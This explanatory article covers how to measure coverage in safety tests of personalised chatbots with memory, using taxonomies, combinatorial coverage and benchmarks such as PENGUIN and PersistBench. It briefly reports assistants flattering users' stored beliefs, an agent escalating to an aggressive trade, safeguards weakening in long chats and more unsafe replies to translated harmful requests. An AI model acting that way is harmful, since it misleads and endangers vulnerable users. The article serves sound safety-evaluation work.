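# Measuring how much of the space of users and conversation histories a chatbot safety test has covered

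## What coverage means when a safety test has to span users and their histories

Test coverage is the share of a stated set of possibilities that a group of tests has reached. Software engineers have long used it to check which parts of a program their tests have run. The idea now also applies to chatbots that remember their users, because their replies depend on who is asking and what that person told them in earlier conversations. Such a chatbot may behave safely with one person and unsafely with another. A developer can test thousands of combinations of user and history before release, perhaps millions, but far more are possible, so someone has to decide whether the tested share is enough.

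### What a personalised assistant takes in

The simplest safety test sends a model a single message, with no information about the user, and checks the reply. A personalised assistant can use more than that message. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions from the user), files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. It does not retain everything, and it looks for stored context only when that context is likely to improve a reply. For testing, this material falls into two parts. The *user profile* is the set of facts about a user that a test fixes, such as age, health and job. The *history* is what the assistant has available from earlier turns and sessions, including stored memories.

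What a chatbot remembers about a user can change over time. ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, saved a list of notes, mostly in response to strong cues such as a direct request to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that writes memories from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a 2026 version meant for hundreds of millions of users and for histories several years long. That version also revises memories as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went. A tester who sends the same message from the same account in June and again in August may therefore be testing the chatbot with different memories.

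A test that leaves out users and their histories can miss failures completely. Suppose someone with a headache asks what to take, and the assistant suggests an over-the-counter painkiller. That is ordinary advice for a healthy adult, but *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that it may seriously harm a user who takes anticoagulants (blood thinners) or has weak kidneys. The reply is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart by reading it alone.

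*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of reply a user-specific unsafe response, meaning one that is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group of users. In one of its examples, a question about the quickest way to start a fire might come from a camper or from someone with a record of arson. Its dataset contains 157 profiles and 1,507 requests that a model ought to refuse for the user in question. Across 18 models, the average refusal rate was 18.6%. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is no guide to current systems, but it does show how many failures a test without profiles would have recorded as correct, helpful answers.

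Conversation histories can produce failures that no single message contains. Wu and colleagues describe an impulsive user who asks for investment advice. The assistant begins cautiously, absorbs the user's optimistic feedback over several rounds, pulls up examples of high returns and finally places an aggressive trade, though each step looks acceptable by itself. Length alone can also cause failures. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, so ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have stopped. OpenAI adds in *Our commitment to community safety* that the warning signs may lie in a pattern across separate conversations. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Legitimizes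 Risks* that even harmless memories can weaken a refusal.

### Suites, judges and failures

A *test suite* is all the conversations, simulated or real, that a safety test uses. The *judge* is the person or model that labels each response safe or unsafe. A *failure* is one conversation in which the judge finds the assistant's behaviour unsafe, and a *failure mode* is a group of failures that the tester counts as the same problem under a stated rule. The rule has to be explicit because the number of failure modes depends on it. If an assistant recommends ibuprofen to one user on blood thinners and aspirin to another, a tester could reasonably record two failure modes or a single one, "missed drug interaction".

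The judge in a safety test must be given the user's context, just as the assistant must. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had another model rate its safety on a seven-point scale, both with and without a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored 5 ("safe") without the profile and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. When the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the prompt, the score with the profile rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge without it. They did not check the judge against human experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction was the same for all three models in both subjects.

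Judges also apply different criteria. In and colleagues used a small model that classified only whether a response fulfilled or refused the request, and it agreed with human annotators on 92 of 100 sampled cases. Under that rule, a reply that helps the user but adds a careful warning would probably count as a failure. A judge like the one Kempermann and colleagues used could pass it. With different judges, two teams could run the same suite on the same assistant and report different failures without either making a mistake.

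### The size of the space

Take as a standing example an illustrative suite, with invented figures, of 2,000 simulated conversations spread evenly over 50 user profiles, 40 conversations each. Ten attributes describe each profile (age band, main health condition, medication, job and so on), and each attribute has four possible values. The number of possible profiles is

4^10 = 1,048,576.

Fifty of them are about 0.005%, or one in 21,000. Now add six features of the history, again with four values each: how long the current conversation has run, say, or how long ago the user mentioned a relevant fact. The total becomes

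4^10 × 4^6 = 4^16 = 4,294,967,296,

or about 4.3 billion. Even if all 2,000 conversations used different combinations, they would reach roughly one in 2.1 million. At one conversation a second, trying every combination once would take 136 years.

That would still give each user only one request, tried once. A chatbot is usually non-deterministic, meaning that the same input and starting state do not always produce the same output, so one safe reply does not show that even the combination tested will always be safe. Other software has these problems too. The international software-testing standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), describes exhaustive testing as impossible in nearly all non-trivial situations. Kempermann and colleagues worry that comprehensive testing of user and scenario combinations may also be intractable, and their study left out memory features.

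The figure of 0.005% carries little information, and a useful coverage measure has to be finer than the fraction of all profiles tested. Some of the million profiles describe people who hardly exist, such as retired teenagers, and most attributes probably make no difference to most questions. The number of facts that have to coincide before the assistant goes wrong matters more. If a failure needs one particular value of one attribute, 50 randomly chosen profiles will almost certainly include a user who has it. If it needs four particular values together, the chance that any of the 50 has all four is about 18%.

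### The three parts of a coverage figure

The ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers, defines coverage in a glossary reproduced by imbus as the degree to which a test suite has exercised specified items, expressed as a percentage. Every coverage figure therefore depends on a list or region to be covered, a rule for when an item counts as covered, and a particular test suite. TMAP's *Coverage, coverage type and coverage ratio*, a guide for software testers, likewise says that a percentage has no meaning until it is clear which possibilities it refers to.

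Changing the list of things to be covered is the easiest way to change the coverage figure. In the running example, the ten attributes have 40 values between them, and 50 sensibly chosen profiles will include every one. The tester can then accurately report that the same suite covers 100% of attribute values or 0.005% of whole profiles.

TMAP describes a case in which full coverage misses a fault. An online book-ordering process has seven paths, and two test orders together cover all seven, so a coverage tool would report 100%. But the software fails to remove a book's discount when a customer cancels that book. The only test that cancels a book then starts a new order, which resets the discount to zero and hides the error. Covering every pair of successive paths would have required a test that cancels a book and then continues with the same order. Tests of an assistant with memory can miss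 faults in the same way, because a fact that a user mentions in one session may cause harm only after something else happens in a later one.

The counting rule gets less attention than the list, but it can change the coverage figure just as much. NIST, the US standards institute, reports two results for the same set of spacecraft tests. The tests include every possible combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, and at least three-quarters of the combinations for about 98% of the pairs. A report could quote either percentage as "pairwise coverage".

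The list can describe the model instead of its users. *RACC* (2026), a set of coverage criteria for language-model safety tests, lists safety-related features of the model's internal activity. One criterion counts a feature as covered if any prompt in the suite activates it above a small threshold. A stricter one requires the feature to be among those that some prompt activates most strongly.

For personalised assistants, it is hard to decide whether a test has covered a fact that is in a user's profile but never becomes relevant. If one of the 50 users takes blood thinners but all 40 of that user's conversations are about job applications, a lenient rule would count blood thinners as covered because a user who takes them appears in the suite. A stricter rule would not, because it requires the fact to bear on what the user asks. ChatGPT uses memory selectively, so it may fail to retrieve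 the fact even when the user asks a relevant question. That could be a failure worth finding, so a tester should record it separately rather than discard it as an uncovered item.

### Coverage, failure rate and number of failure modes

Coverage, failure rate and richness are different measures, though people often confuse them. Coverage is how much of the space of users and conversation histories the testers tried. The *failure rate* is the share of conversations that end in failure. *Richness* is the number of different failure modes that exist, whether or not anyone has found them. The three can vary independently, as these invented results show.

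| Test (2,000 conversations each) | Attribute values tried | Failures | Failure modes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, 50 profiles | 40 of 40 | 400 (20%) | 1 |
| Assistant B, same suite | 40 of 40 | 12 (0.6%) | 12 |
| Assistant B, one profile only | 10 of 40 | 0 | 0 |

Assistant A fails often but always in the same way, perhaps because it ignores stored information about medication whenever a user asks about pain relief. One repair might clear all 400 failures. Assistant B fails far less often but has at least twelve separate problems. Each turned up only once, so there are likely others that the suite did not hit. The two tests have the same coverage because coverage depends on what the tester sent, not on how the assistant replied. In the bottom row, Assistant B never fails, but the tester has learned only that it is probably safe for one sort of person.

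The failure rate describes the suite, and it carries over to real users only if the tester drew the conversations in the proportions in which real ones occur. A suite in which one user in five takes blood thinners will overstate how often Assistant A fails in ordinary use. Including that many may be a sensible way to find the problem, but the 20% failure rate then doesn't predict the rate among real users. Richness is even harder to measure, because the tester doesn't know how many failure modes the test missed. TMAP makes the same point about ordinary software, where testers can never claim to have found even 60% of the defects because they don't know how many there are. TMAP also argues that higher coverage means a smaller chance of remaining defects. For an assistant, that holds only to the extent that the items on the list are related to how it fails.

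### Four families of measure

The measures in use fall into four families, and they differ most in what they divide by.

A scenario taxonomy is an organised list of the situations, user types and harms that a test should include, and its denominator is the number of entries. Combination counts measure *t*-way coverage, the share of all possible value combinations of any *t* attributes that appear in the suite. The denominator is the number of possible combinations, and *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* uses the untested share to gauge the remaining risk. Embedding measures turn each conversation into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together, and then measure how widely the suite spreads. This spread, measured as an average distance, has no denominator unless the tester first defines a region, such as the one that real users'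 conversations occupy. Discovery curves plot the number of distinct failure modes found against the amount of testing done. Their denominator is the number of failure modes that exist, which is unknown, so testers have to estimate it from how often they find the same ones again.

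## Listing what has to be covered: profile attributes, history features and kinds of harm

Coverage for a personalised assistant is usually measured against a scenario taxonomy, a list that combines facts about the user, features of the conversation history and kinds of harm. Most of the choices testers make when they build the taxonomy change the coverage score that the same test suite receives.

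### Building the list

The tester first lists the profile attributes that can turn a safe reply into an unsafe one when they change. For example, advice about a headache may be safe or unsafe depending on the user's medication. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, measured how much individual attributes matter using PENGUIN, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) that describes each user by ten attributes: age, gender, marital status, profession, economic status, education, physical health, mental health, history of self-harm and current emotion. In 1,000 cases, they gave the model only one attribute and had GPT-4o, which was given the whole profile, score the reply from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.12 when the model was given no attributes. It rose to 3.97 with the user's mental health and 3.90 with emotion, but only to 3.33 with gender.

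That ranking is partly a result of the scoring, because a third of each score rewards empathy and a model that knows how the user feels can easily gain points. A tester who worries mainly about drug interactions would probably rank the attributes differently. A low average also doesn't justify dropping an attribute. On 50 cases, Wu and colleagues tried all 120 possible sets of three attributes, and the best set for each user beat the three attributes with the highest averages. Some of that gap is luck, since the best of 120 noisy scores will always look good, but the result fits the idea that a fact that is irrelevant to most people can still be decisive for a few.

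Next, the tester divides each attribute into values, ideally at the points where the safe answer changes. In the running example, medication might have the values "none", "blood thinner", "antidepressant" and "other prescription". Divisions chosen for convenience can go wrong. PENGUIN's age bands, for example, start at 18 and end at "55+", which leaves out children and puts a 56-year-old office worker in the same band as a 90-year-old.

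History is harder to cut up because it is a sequence. The standing example reduces it to six features, and these are possible values for them, all invented:

| History feature | Four values |
|---|---|
| Length of the current conversation | 1 turn; 2–10; 11–50; more than 50 |
| Number of earlier sessions | none; 1–3; 4–20; more than 20 |
| Recurring theme | none; money; health; low mood |
| When the user disclosed the risky fact | this conversation; the previous session; weeks ago; over a year ago |
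| How often the user has mentioned it | once; twice; 3–10 times; more than 10 |
| What memory returns | nothing; the exact fact; a vague summary; an outdated version |

The last feature needs the most care, because the tester does not fully control it. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planted one sensitive disclosure in each simulated history and let three memory systems select what to pass to the model. Depending on the system, they passed on the disclosure in only 23% to 30% of cases. At the lower rate, running all 2,400 of the benchmark's prompts would show the model the disclosure about 550 times.

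Memory settings can also reverse a result. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the assistant only the memories whose text was similar enough to the user's question. As they raised the similarity threshold from 0% to 60%, the share of cases in which irrelevant memories distorted the reply fell from 50% to zero, but the share in which the assistant failed to make proper use of a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Test results at one setting are therefore weak evidence about the same assistant at another.

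Harm categories are easy to confuse with subjects of conversation. PENGUIN's seven domains (life, education, relationships, health, social, finance and career) are subjects. U-SafeBench, the benchmark of 157 profiles that In and colleagues built, instead sorts its cases by whether they involve harm to physical health, harm to mental health, or help with illegal or unethical acts. A conversation about a career can harm someone's mental health, so a taxonomy needs both lists. Reporting results by harm category also shows differences that an overall average hides. On average, models refused 42.7% of the U-SafeBench requests that involved illegal or unethical acts, but only 10.3% of those that put physical health at risk.

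Finally, the tester removes combinations that cannot occur. A user with no earlier sessions cannot have disclosed something in the previous session, weeks ago or over a year ago. This rules out three of the 16 pairings of number of earlier sessions and time of disclosure, which cuts the 4.3 billion combinations in the standing example to about 3.5 billion. That is still far too many to test, but the report will no longer list impossible combinations as gaps.

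Removing combinations from the list risks excluding people who are merely unusual. PENGUIN's rules for generating profiles reasonably put the chance of a PhD at about zero for users aged 18 to 24, but they also put the chance of severe financial difficulty at about zero for people who work in finance or law. A lawyer with ruinous gambling debts is rare but possible, and ordinary investment advice might be dangerous for that user. It would be safer to mark such combinations as rare and keep them in the list.

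### Where the entries come from

Psychological research is a natural source of user attributes, and Wu and colleagues base PENGUIN's on work about vulnerability, decision-making and social support. Attributes drawn from this research tend to be broad traits that a questionnaire would record, so PENGUIN has one for marital status but none for medication. Much of the research also predates chatbots and concerns other situations. For psychological vulnerability, for example, Wu and colleagues cite a 1980 paper by Steven Zarit and colleagues on the burden felt by relatives of impaired elderly people.

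Testers can take kinds of harm from developers' policies and from laws. In *Inverting the Shield*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew on 16 policies from nine AI companies and on prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. Such texts have authority, and a tester can trace each case back to a rule. But acceptable-use policies mostly describe what users must not do, so they are little help in identifying harms to a well-meaning person who asks an ordinary question and gets an answer that is dangerous for them. The policies also have gaps. Lu and colleagues found no explicit emphasis on several scientific fields, including pharmacy and medicine, and had to steer their test generator towards those fields separately.

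Real usage shows what people ask, but researchers outside the AI companies often have to use a substitute. Half of PENGUIN's 14,000 scenarios come from Reddit. The team collected about 250,000 posts from each of 16 forums, such as r/povertyfinance and r/SuicideWatch, and kept the roughly 0.4% in which GPT-4o found at least seven of ten background facts. They argue that a lower threshold would have left too little context to tell users apart, and that requiring all ten facts would have left too few posts.

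That filter removes nearly everyone who says little about themselves, including, presumably, people in acute distress who write only two lines. After two conversations, an assistant will often have only two or three facts about a user, so the filter discards the people who most resemble the assistant's ordinary users.

The surviving profiles are also less reliable than they look. The filtering instructions let the model count a fact as present if the post hinted at it, and the team later told the model to guess any value it could not find. The ten facts included the user's current situation, which almost any post would contain, but not self-harm history. Self-harm history is one of PENGUIN's ten attributes and had the third-largest effect on the scores, yet none of the seven example records from Reddit that the team published has an entry for it.

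Records of past incidents are useful because they describe harm that really happened, but they leave out harm that nobody reported. That probably includes much of the slow kind, where an assistant nudges someone in a bad direction over months. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, adds that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. People whose problems never reach an English-speaking journalist are therefore missing from the record.

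### What four benchmarks vary and hold fixed

The four benchmarks make different choices, and their fixed dimensions matter as much as the varied ones.

| Benchmark | Profile dimensions that vary | History dimensions that vary | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PENGUIN | Ten attributes, across seven subjects | None | One question; the model gets the whole profile or none of it |
| U-SafeBench | Medical condition or criminal record | None | One request; the prompt states the profile outright |
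| PersistBench | Subject of the memories; type of belief | Number of memories, from 4 to 16 | Ready-made text as memories; no use of tools |
| HUSH-Bench | Ten fictional personas | What memory supplies: nothing, the full history or one of three systems' selections | One sensitive disclosure, made once; English only |

The main test in all four uses a single message from the user. Pulipaka and colleagues checked whether this mattered by placing 150 of their questions at the end of longer conversations, and the failure rates stayed close to the originals. Their benchmark measures cross-domain leakage, where irrelevant memories distort a reply, and sycophancy, where the assistant agrees with a user's stored beliefs when it should be objective. The result is reassuring for those two problems, but it doesn't show whether a refusal will hold up after a hundred messages about suicide.

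Even when a test suite varies a dimension, it may barely test some of its values. Of PersistBench's 200 sycophancy cases, 81 concern professional beliefs and only four concern finance. Finance had the highest average failure rate, 98.6%, which matches 71 failures in 72 trials (18 models on four cases). Finance would count as covered under any rule that requires only one test, but four cases are weak evidence for a conclusion about financial advice.

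Two dimensions can also vary together, making it unclear which one caused a failure. In U-SafeBench, each model refuses physical-health risks at almost the same rate as agent tasks, in which the assistant acts on the user's behalf (24.4% and 23.3% for GPT-4o). This is probably because In and colleagues created many of the health cases from a shopping template, "I want to buy" followed by a product that the user should avoid. The models may be poor at recognizing health risks, or just at refusing to place orders. To separate these explanations, a suite would need health questions that don't involve purchases and purchases that don't involve health risks.

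How researchers select cases also shapes a benchmark. For some of its requests, U-SafeBench kept a case only when human annotators and GPT-4o agreed on which users it would endanger, which removed doubtful cases. PersistBench used an automated search that favoured combinations of memories and questions on which three models failed. This finds hard cases efficiently, but situations that those three models handled well were less likely to enter the benchmark, even if another assistant would fail on them.

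HUSH-Bench tests whether an assistant brings up private history without a reason, and its fixed features follow from that purpose. Its users disclose the sensitive fact only once, so that repetition cannot explain why the assistant mentions it. As a result, the benchmark cannot show what happens when someone returns to the same painful subject every week. A separate experiment varied whether the user invited the assistant to draw on earlier conversations. In 200 matched pairs for each of four models, the invitation raised the score for use of the planted fact by 27 to 41 points on a 0–100 scale. A user's passing request to "use that context" is therefore a reasonable candidate for the list of history features.

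### Why one test per rule is a weak standard

Lu and colleagues define policy clause coverage as the percentage of unique policy rules for which a test suite contains at least one violating query. They built a system called POLARIS to raise it. POLARIS splits each policy into single prohibitions, so that "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two rules, and rewrites them as logical formulas. It then links the people, objects and actions in those formulas in a network and follows random paths through the network to find situations that break a rule. A language model writes up each situation as a request. POLARIS reached 100% coverage on all 13 sets of rules for which the team reports results.

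That score is easier to reach than it sounds, since AirBench, an existing set of harmful requests, also covered every clause in nine of the 13 sets, including OpenAI's. When the team ran both on the model Mistral-7B, one judge counted 2,850 failures from AirBench and 13,722 from POLARIS. Two suites can therefore have the same clause coverage and expose very different numbers of failures. The comparison does not prove that each POLARIS request was better, because POLARIS probably sent many more of them (it wrote 28,660 in the team's cost test).

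Suppose, as an illustration, that a rule forbids medical advice that would endanger the user, and that the assistant breaks it for 5% of the combinations of user and history in which the subject comes up. A single randomly chosen test has a 5% chance of exposing the problem. Forty independent tests have a chance of

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%.

Clause coverage is 100% in both cases.

The single test for a rule may also fail to test that rule. An evaluation of POLARIS's requests found that 92.9% of them matched the policy. If a suite had one request for each of 82 rules and the same share failed to match, about six rules would count as covered by requests that did not break them, unless someone checked. POLARIS also works only with single messages, so a rule can count as covered even if no test gave the assistant a user profile or a history.

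### How the list changes the score

The size of the entries affects the coverage score. The scores for OpenAI's policy move in steps of one thirteenth and those for Anthropic's in steps of one eighty-second, which suggests that POLARIS split the policies into 13 and 82 rules. Missing one rule would lower a suite's score by 7.7 percentage points on OpenAI's policy and 1.2 points on Anthropic's. The difference comes from how the two texts divide into rules and doesn't show which omission is more dangerous.

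Merging attribute values raises coverage without adding tests. Suppose the 50 profiles in the running example include nobody who takes antidepressants. They cover 39 of the 40 attribute values, or 97.5%. If the tester folds antidepressants into "other prescription", the same profiles cover 39 of 39. Merging has a far larger effect on the share of possible profiles tested. Cutting every attribute from four values to two reduces the number of possible profiles from 1,048,576 to 1,024 and raises that share from 0.005% to 4.9%, provided the 50 profiles still differ from one another.

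Testers should merge values only when they have evidence that the assistant treats the merged users alike and that the same reply is safe for all of them. For example, they don't need to test every brand of the same painkiller. PENGUIN lists three values for physical health: "good", "chronic disease" and "serious illness". A user with asthma would cover "chronic disease", so a suite could reach 100% coverage on health without including anyone with kidney disease that makes ibuprofen dangerous. One of PENGUIN's published example profiles has "average" health, which isn't on the list, so a tester would have to decide how to classify it before counting it.

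A missing dimension is harder to notice than a coarse one, because leaving it out doesn't lower the coverage score. If the tester in the standing example lists only the 40 attribute values and eight kinds of harm, and the suite reaches all of them, coverage is 48 of 48, even though every simulated user is in their first session. When the tester adds the 24 history values from the earlier table, the same 2,000 conversations with the same assistant reach only 11 of them, and coverage drops to 59 of 72, or 82%.

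Counting combinations of values, the *t*-way approach, does not solve this problem, because it can only combine dimensions that are already on the list.

### Finding what the list leaves out

Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people for whom testers wrote a list of harms and the people who use the system. (A threat model is the set of harms, attacks and situations that a test considers.) Gaikwad is responding to claims that automated testing can replace human testers. An automated attacker may search a fixed list faster and more thoroughly than people can, but searching harder does not reveal that a harm is missing from the list. Similarly, makers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people, and the devices missed dangerously low oxygen in Black patients nearly three times as often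 as in white patients. More tests on light-skinned people would not have revealed the problem.

To test whether such a gap exists in a language model, Gaikwad sent Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a sample of requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The results exclude requests for copyrighted text, because a refusal was hard to tell from an inability to write in the language. The model gave no unsafe replies to the remaining 75 requests in English, but it gave unsafe replies to 35 of the 375 translated requests (9.3%). The difference is probably real, but the evidence is modest, because the 375 are the same 75 requests in five translations and so are not independent, and because a small model labelled the replies without a check by native speakers.

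The experiment also supports only half of the argument. It kept HarmBench's list of harms and changed the language, so it shows what a tester misses by leaving out a dimension, but it did not uncover a kind of harm absent from the list. A tester could ask a capable model to propose new entries. It is an open question whether the model's proposals would match those of people who know the place where an assistant will be used. Gaikwad accepts that the argument would fail if an automated attacker working from an English-centred list found local harms as often as local testers do.

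The easiest remedy Gaikwad proposes is for developers to state which languages, jurisdictions and settings their benchmark leaves out. Another is to measure how quickly testers find kinds of harm that nobody has catalogued. A practical way to do this is to have the judge assign each failure to an entry in the taxonomy, or to "other" if none fits. Someone regularly reads the failures marked "other", and when several share a feature, that feature becomes a new entry.

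For example (with invented figures), a team might sort 300 user complaints a month and find that the number fitting nothing on its list rises from 12 (4%) in March to 33 (11%) in June. Eleven of the June complaints involve advice meant for someone else, such as when a user who takes blood thinners asks about a child's fever and the assistant answers as if the child took them. Pulipaka and colleagues found this type of failure in real models, which applied the user's attributes to a third person in 45.1% of the relevant cases. The team adds an attribute, "whom the advice is for", with four values. Its suite has tested only one of them, "the user", so measured coverage falls from 59 of 72 values (82%) to 60 of 76 (79%), which is more accurate.

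A growing "other" category suggests that the taxonomy is missing entries, but a small one is weaker evidence that it is complete. Judges may put odd cases under the nearest entry, which a team can check by having two people sort the same sample separately. If every conversation in the suite started from an entry in the taxonomy, few failures will fall outside it. The category is useful only if some material comes from elsewhere, such as real conversations, complaints, or testers whose only instruction is to use the assistant as they normally would.

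## Counting combinations of attributes and orders of events

A test suite can include every attribute on its list and still miss a failure that occurs only when two attributes are combined. For example, an assistant might give good advice to heavy drinkers and to people on blood thinners, yet overlook the danger to a heavy drinker who takes blood thinners. Counting combinations shows how many of these joint cases a suite has tested. Different orders of events in a user's history can be counted in a similar way.

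### Pairs, triples and quadruples

Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write *t*-way coverage as a fraction:

*t*-way coverage = different *t*-way combinations in the suite ÷ possible *t*-way combinations.

A *t*-way combination is a choice of *t* attributes with one value for each. "Over 75 and taking a blood thinner" is a 2-way combination, and it counts as the same one whatever the user's job or mood. With *k* attributes of *v* values each, the denominator is C(*k*, *t*) × *v*^*t*, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* attributes from *k*. For the ten four-valued attributes in the running example, that gives

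- pairs: 45 × 16 = 720
- triples: 120 × 64 = 7,680
- quadruples: 210 × 256 = 53,760.

A single profile covers 45 pairs, 120 triples and 210 quadruples of attribute values, so a modest test suite can cover many of them.

Suppose the tester draws the 50 profiles at random, with every value equally likely and independent of the others. A particular combination of *t* values has a chance of 1/4^*t* of appearing in any one profile, and (1 − 1/4^*t*)^50 of appearing in none. The expected coverage is therefore

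1 − (1 − 1/4^*t*)^50.

| Combination | Number possible | Expected from 50 random profiles | Upper limit for any 50 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 40 (100%) | 100% |
| Pairs | 720 | 691 (96%) | 100% |
| Triples | 7,680 | 4,185 (54%) | 78% |
| Quadruples | 53,760 | 9,555 (18%) | 20% |

A developer could truthfully report 96%, 54% or 18% for the same 50 profiles, depending on *t*.

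Any four attributes have 256 possible combinations of values, and 50 profiles can include at most 50 of them, or about 20%. Random profiles already come within two percentage points of that limit, so choosing the 50 more carefully would hardly help, and the tester needs more profiles to cover many more combinations.

A tester can use more profiles without running more conversations. If each of the 2,000 conversations had its own randomly drawn user, expected coverage of quadruples would rise from 18% to 99.96%, leaving about 21 of the 53,760 untried. However, the tester would learn very little about any one user.

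Under the stricter counting rule, a fact must bear on what the user asks. A tester can apply this rule by treating the subject of the request as an eleventh attribute. "Takes a blood thinner, drinks heavily, asks about pain relief" then counts as one triple.

### Covering every combination with few tests

A covering array is a set of tests in which every *t*-way combination appears at least once. Designers try to make it as small as possible. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) gives an example with ten yes-or-no attributes, which allow 1,024 different tests and 180 pairs of values. Six tests cover all 180 pairs. The number of tests needed grows slowly as attributes are added. By the formula in the same paper, ten tests are enough for 126 yes-or-no attributes.

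Four-valued attributes need more profiles. Any two of them have 16 pairs of values, so the running example needs at least 16 profiles, and a simple construction uses 28. If each attribute's values are numbered from 1 to 4, 16 profiles can cover every pair among the first five attributes. Repeating each profile's five numbers for the other five attributes covers most of the remaining pairs. The only pairs missing are those in which an attribute and its copy have different numbers. Twelve more profiles cover these, each using one number for all of the first five attributes and a different number for all of the rest. These 28 profiles cover all 720 pairs, whereas 50 random ones miss about 29.

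Covering all triples takes at least 64 profiles, and all quadruples at least 256. Software testers have usually stopped at a small *t* because recorded faults have tended to involve few parameters. In the studies that Qin and colleagues summarise, one parameter alone accounted for 29% to 82% of faults, two together for 6% to 47%, three for 2% to 19% and four for 1% to 7%. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) later applied covering arrays to machine learning in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*. They tested a simulated self-driving car, but added other search methods because a fault can depend on more than *t* parameters. Conventional programs often fail when a line of code checks two or three variables. A language model processes its whole context at once, and it is an open question whether its failures follow the same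 pattern.

### Impossible combinations, unequal values and repeated tests

The running example has 16 dimensions, including its six history features, and 1,920 pairs of values. Three pairings of earlier sessions and time of disclosure are impossible, and excluding them leaves 1,917 pairs. Any triple that contains an impossible pair is also impossible, so 168 of the 35,840 triples are excluded too. If the impossible combinations were counted, no suite could reach 100% coverage.

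Some constraints rule out larger combinations without ruling out any pair. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a computer system cannot combine Linux, Internet Explorer and a local network. This rule cuts the number of complete configurations from 36 to 34, but every pair is still possible, and nine tests cover them all. Deleting an invalid test can also leave valid pairs uncovered. A conversation with one impossible pair among its 16 dimensions still contains 119 other pairs, some of which may not appear in any other test.

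Real attributes rarely have the same number of values. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that act as companions, describes its simulated users with 23 attributes that have 170 values in total. Two attributes with two values each have four combinations, and 50 random profiles will almost certainly include them all. Two attributes with 12 values each have 144 combinations, of which 50 random profiles would cover about 29%. An overall average would include 36 times as many combinations from the second pair of attributes as from the first, so a tester should also look at the coverage for each pair of attributes.

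*CompanionSafe* uses 100 simulated users for each of its 13 safety categories and keeps only the attributes relevant to that category. This avoids using tests on irrelevant facts. But two attributes that are never relevant to the same category never appear together in a profile, no matter how many users are added under the same rule.

As with policy rules, covering a combination once may not be enough. If an assistant fails in 10% of the conversations where a combination occurs, a tester needs 29 such conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Covering arrays developed from orthogonal arrays, in which every combination appears the same fixed number of times. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) explains that covering arrays instead require each combination to appear at least once.

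Suppose a failure requires four particular values and then occurs 10% of the time, and every user asks a question that could trigger it. Testing 50 random profiles with 40 conversations each has about an 18% chance of exposing the failure, because usually none of the profiles has all four values. Two thousand random profiles with one conversation each almost certainly include the combination, on average about eight times, but the chance of seeing the failure is still only 54%. Quadruple coverage of 99.96% would therefore be too reassuring on its own. A report should also include the number of conversations that tested each combination, or at least the smallest of those numbers.

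### The order of events in a history

Attributes describe a user at one moment, but a history happens in an order, and the order can change which reply is safe. Here are six invented event types for the running example:

- A: the user says that they take a blood thinner
- B: the user says that their doctor has stopped the blood thinner
- C: the user mentions feeling very low
- D: the user has a long conversation about something else
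- E: the assistant's memory system rewrites its notes
- F: the user asks about pain relief.

If the order is A, B, F, the user stopped the drug before asking. If B comes before A, the user has presumably started taking it again, and ordinary advice about painkillers could be dangerous. Both histories contain the same facts, so counting attribute values would not distinguish them.

Six event types make 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ordered triples of different events. A history in which each event happens once covers 20 of them, because there are 20 ways to choose three events and each choice occurs in only one order. The same history in reverse covers a different 20. Together they cover 40 of the 120, or a third.

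Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*, introduced the sequence covering array, a set of tests in which any *t* events occur in every possible order, possibly with other events between them. The design allows intervening events because, in the reports that NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* describes, failures generally depended on whether one event had happened before another, however long before.

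Two tests are always enough to cover every ordered pair of events, because any order and its reverse include them all. For triples, Kuhn and colleagues generate many random orders, choose the one that covers the most untried triples, add its reverse and repeat. They prove that the reverse always adds as many new triples as the order just chosen. NIST lists an array of ten tests that covers all 120 ordered triples of six events, which have 720 possible complete orders. For ten events, which have 3,628,800 complete orders, 14 tests cover every triple. Covering every order of any four events takes 38 tests when there are six events and 72 when there are ten.

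The team developed the method for a system that connected several devices to a laptop. The system's steps had about 7,000 valid, distinct orders, and people had to plug in equipment by hand for each test. Six of the 12 initial tests broke the rule that an application must be open before it can run a scan, so the team swapped steps or wrote valid replacements. Several of the errors they found did not come from any pair of events, so a two-test design would have missed them.

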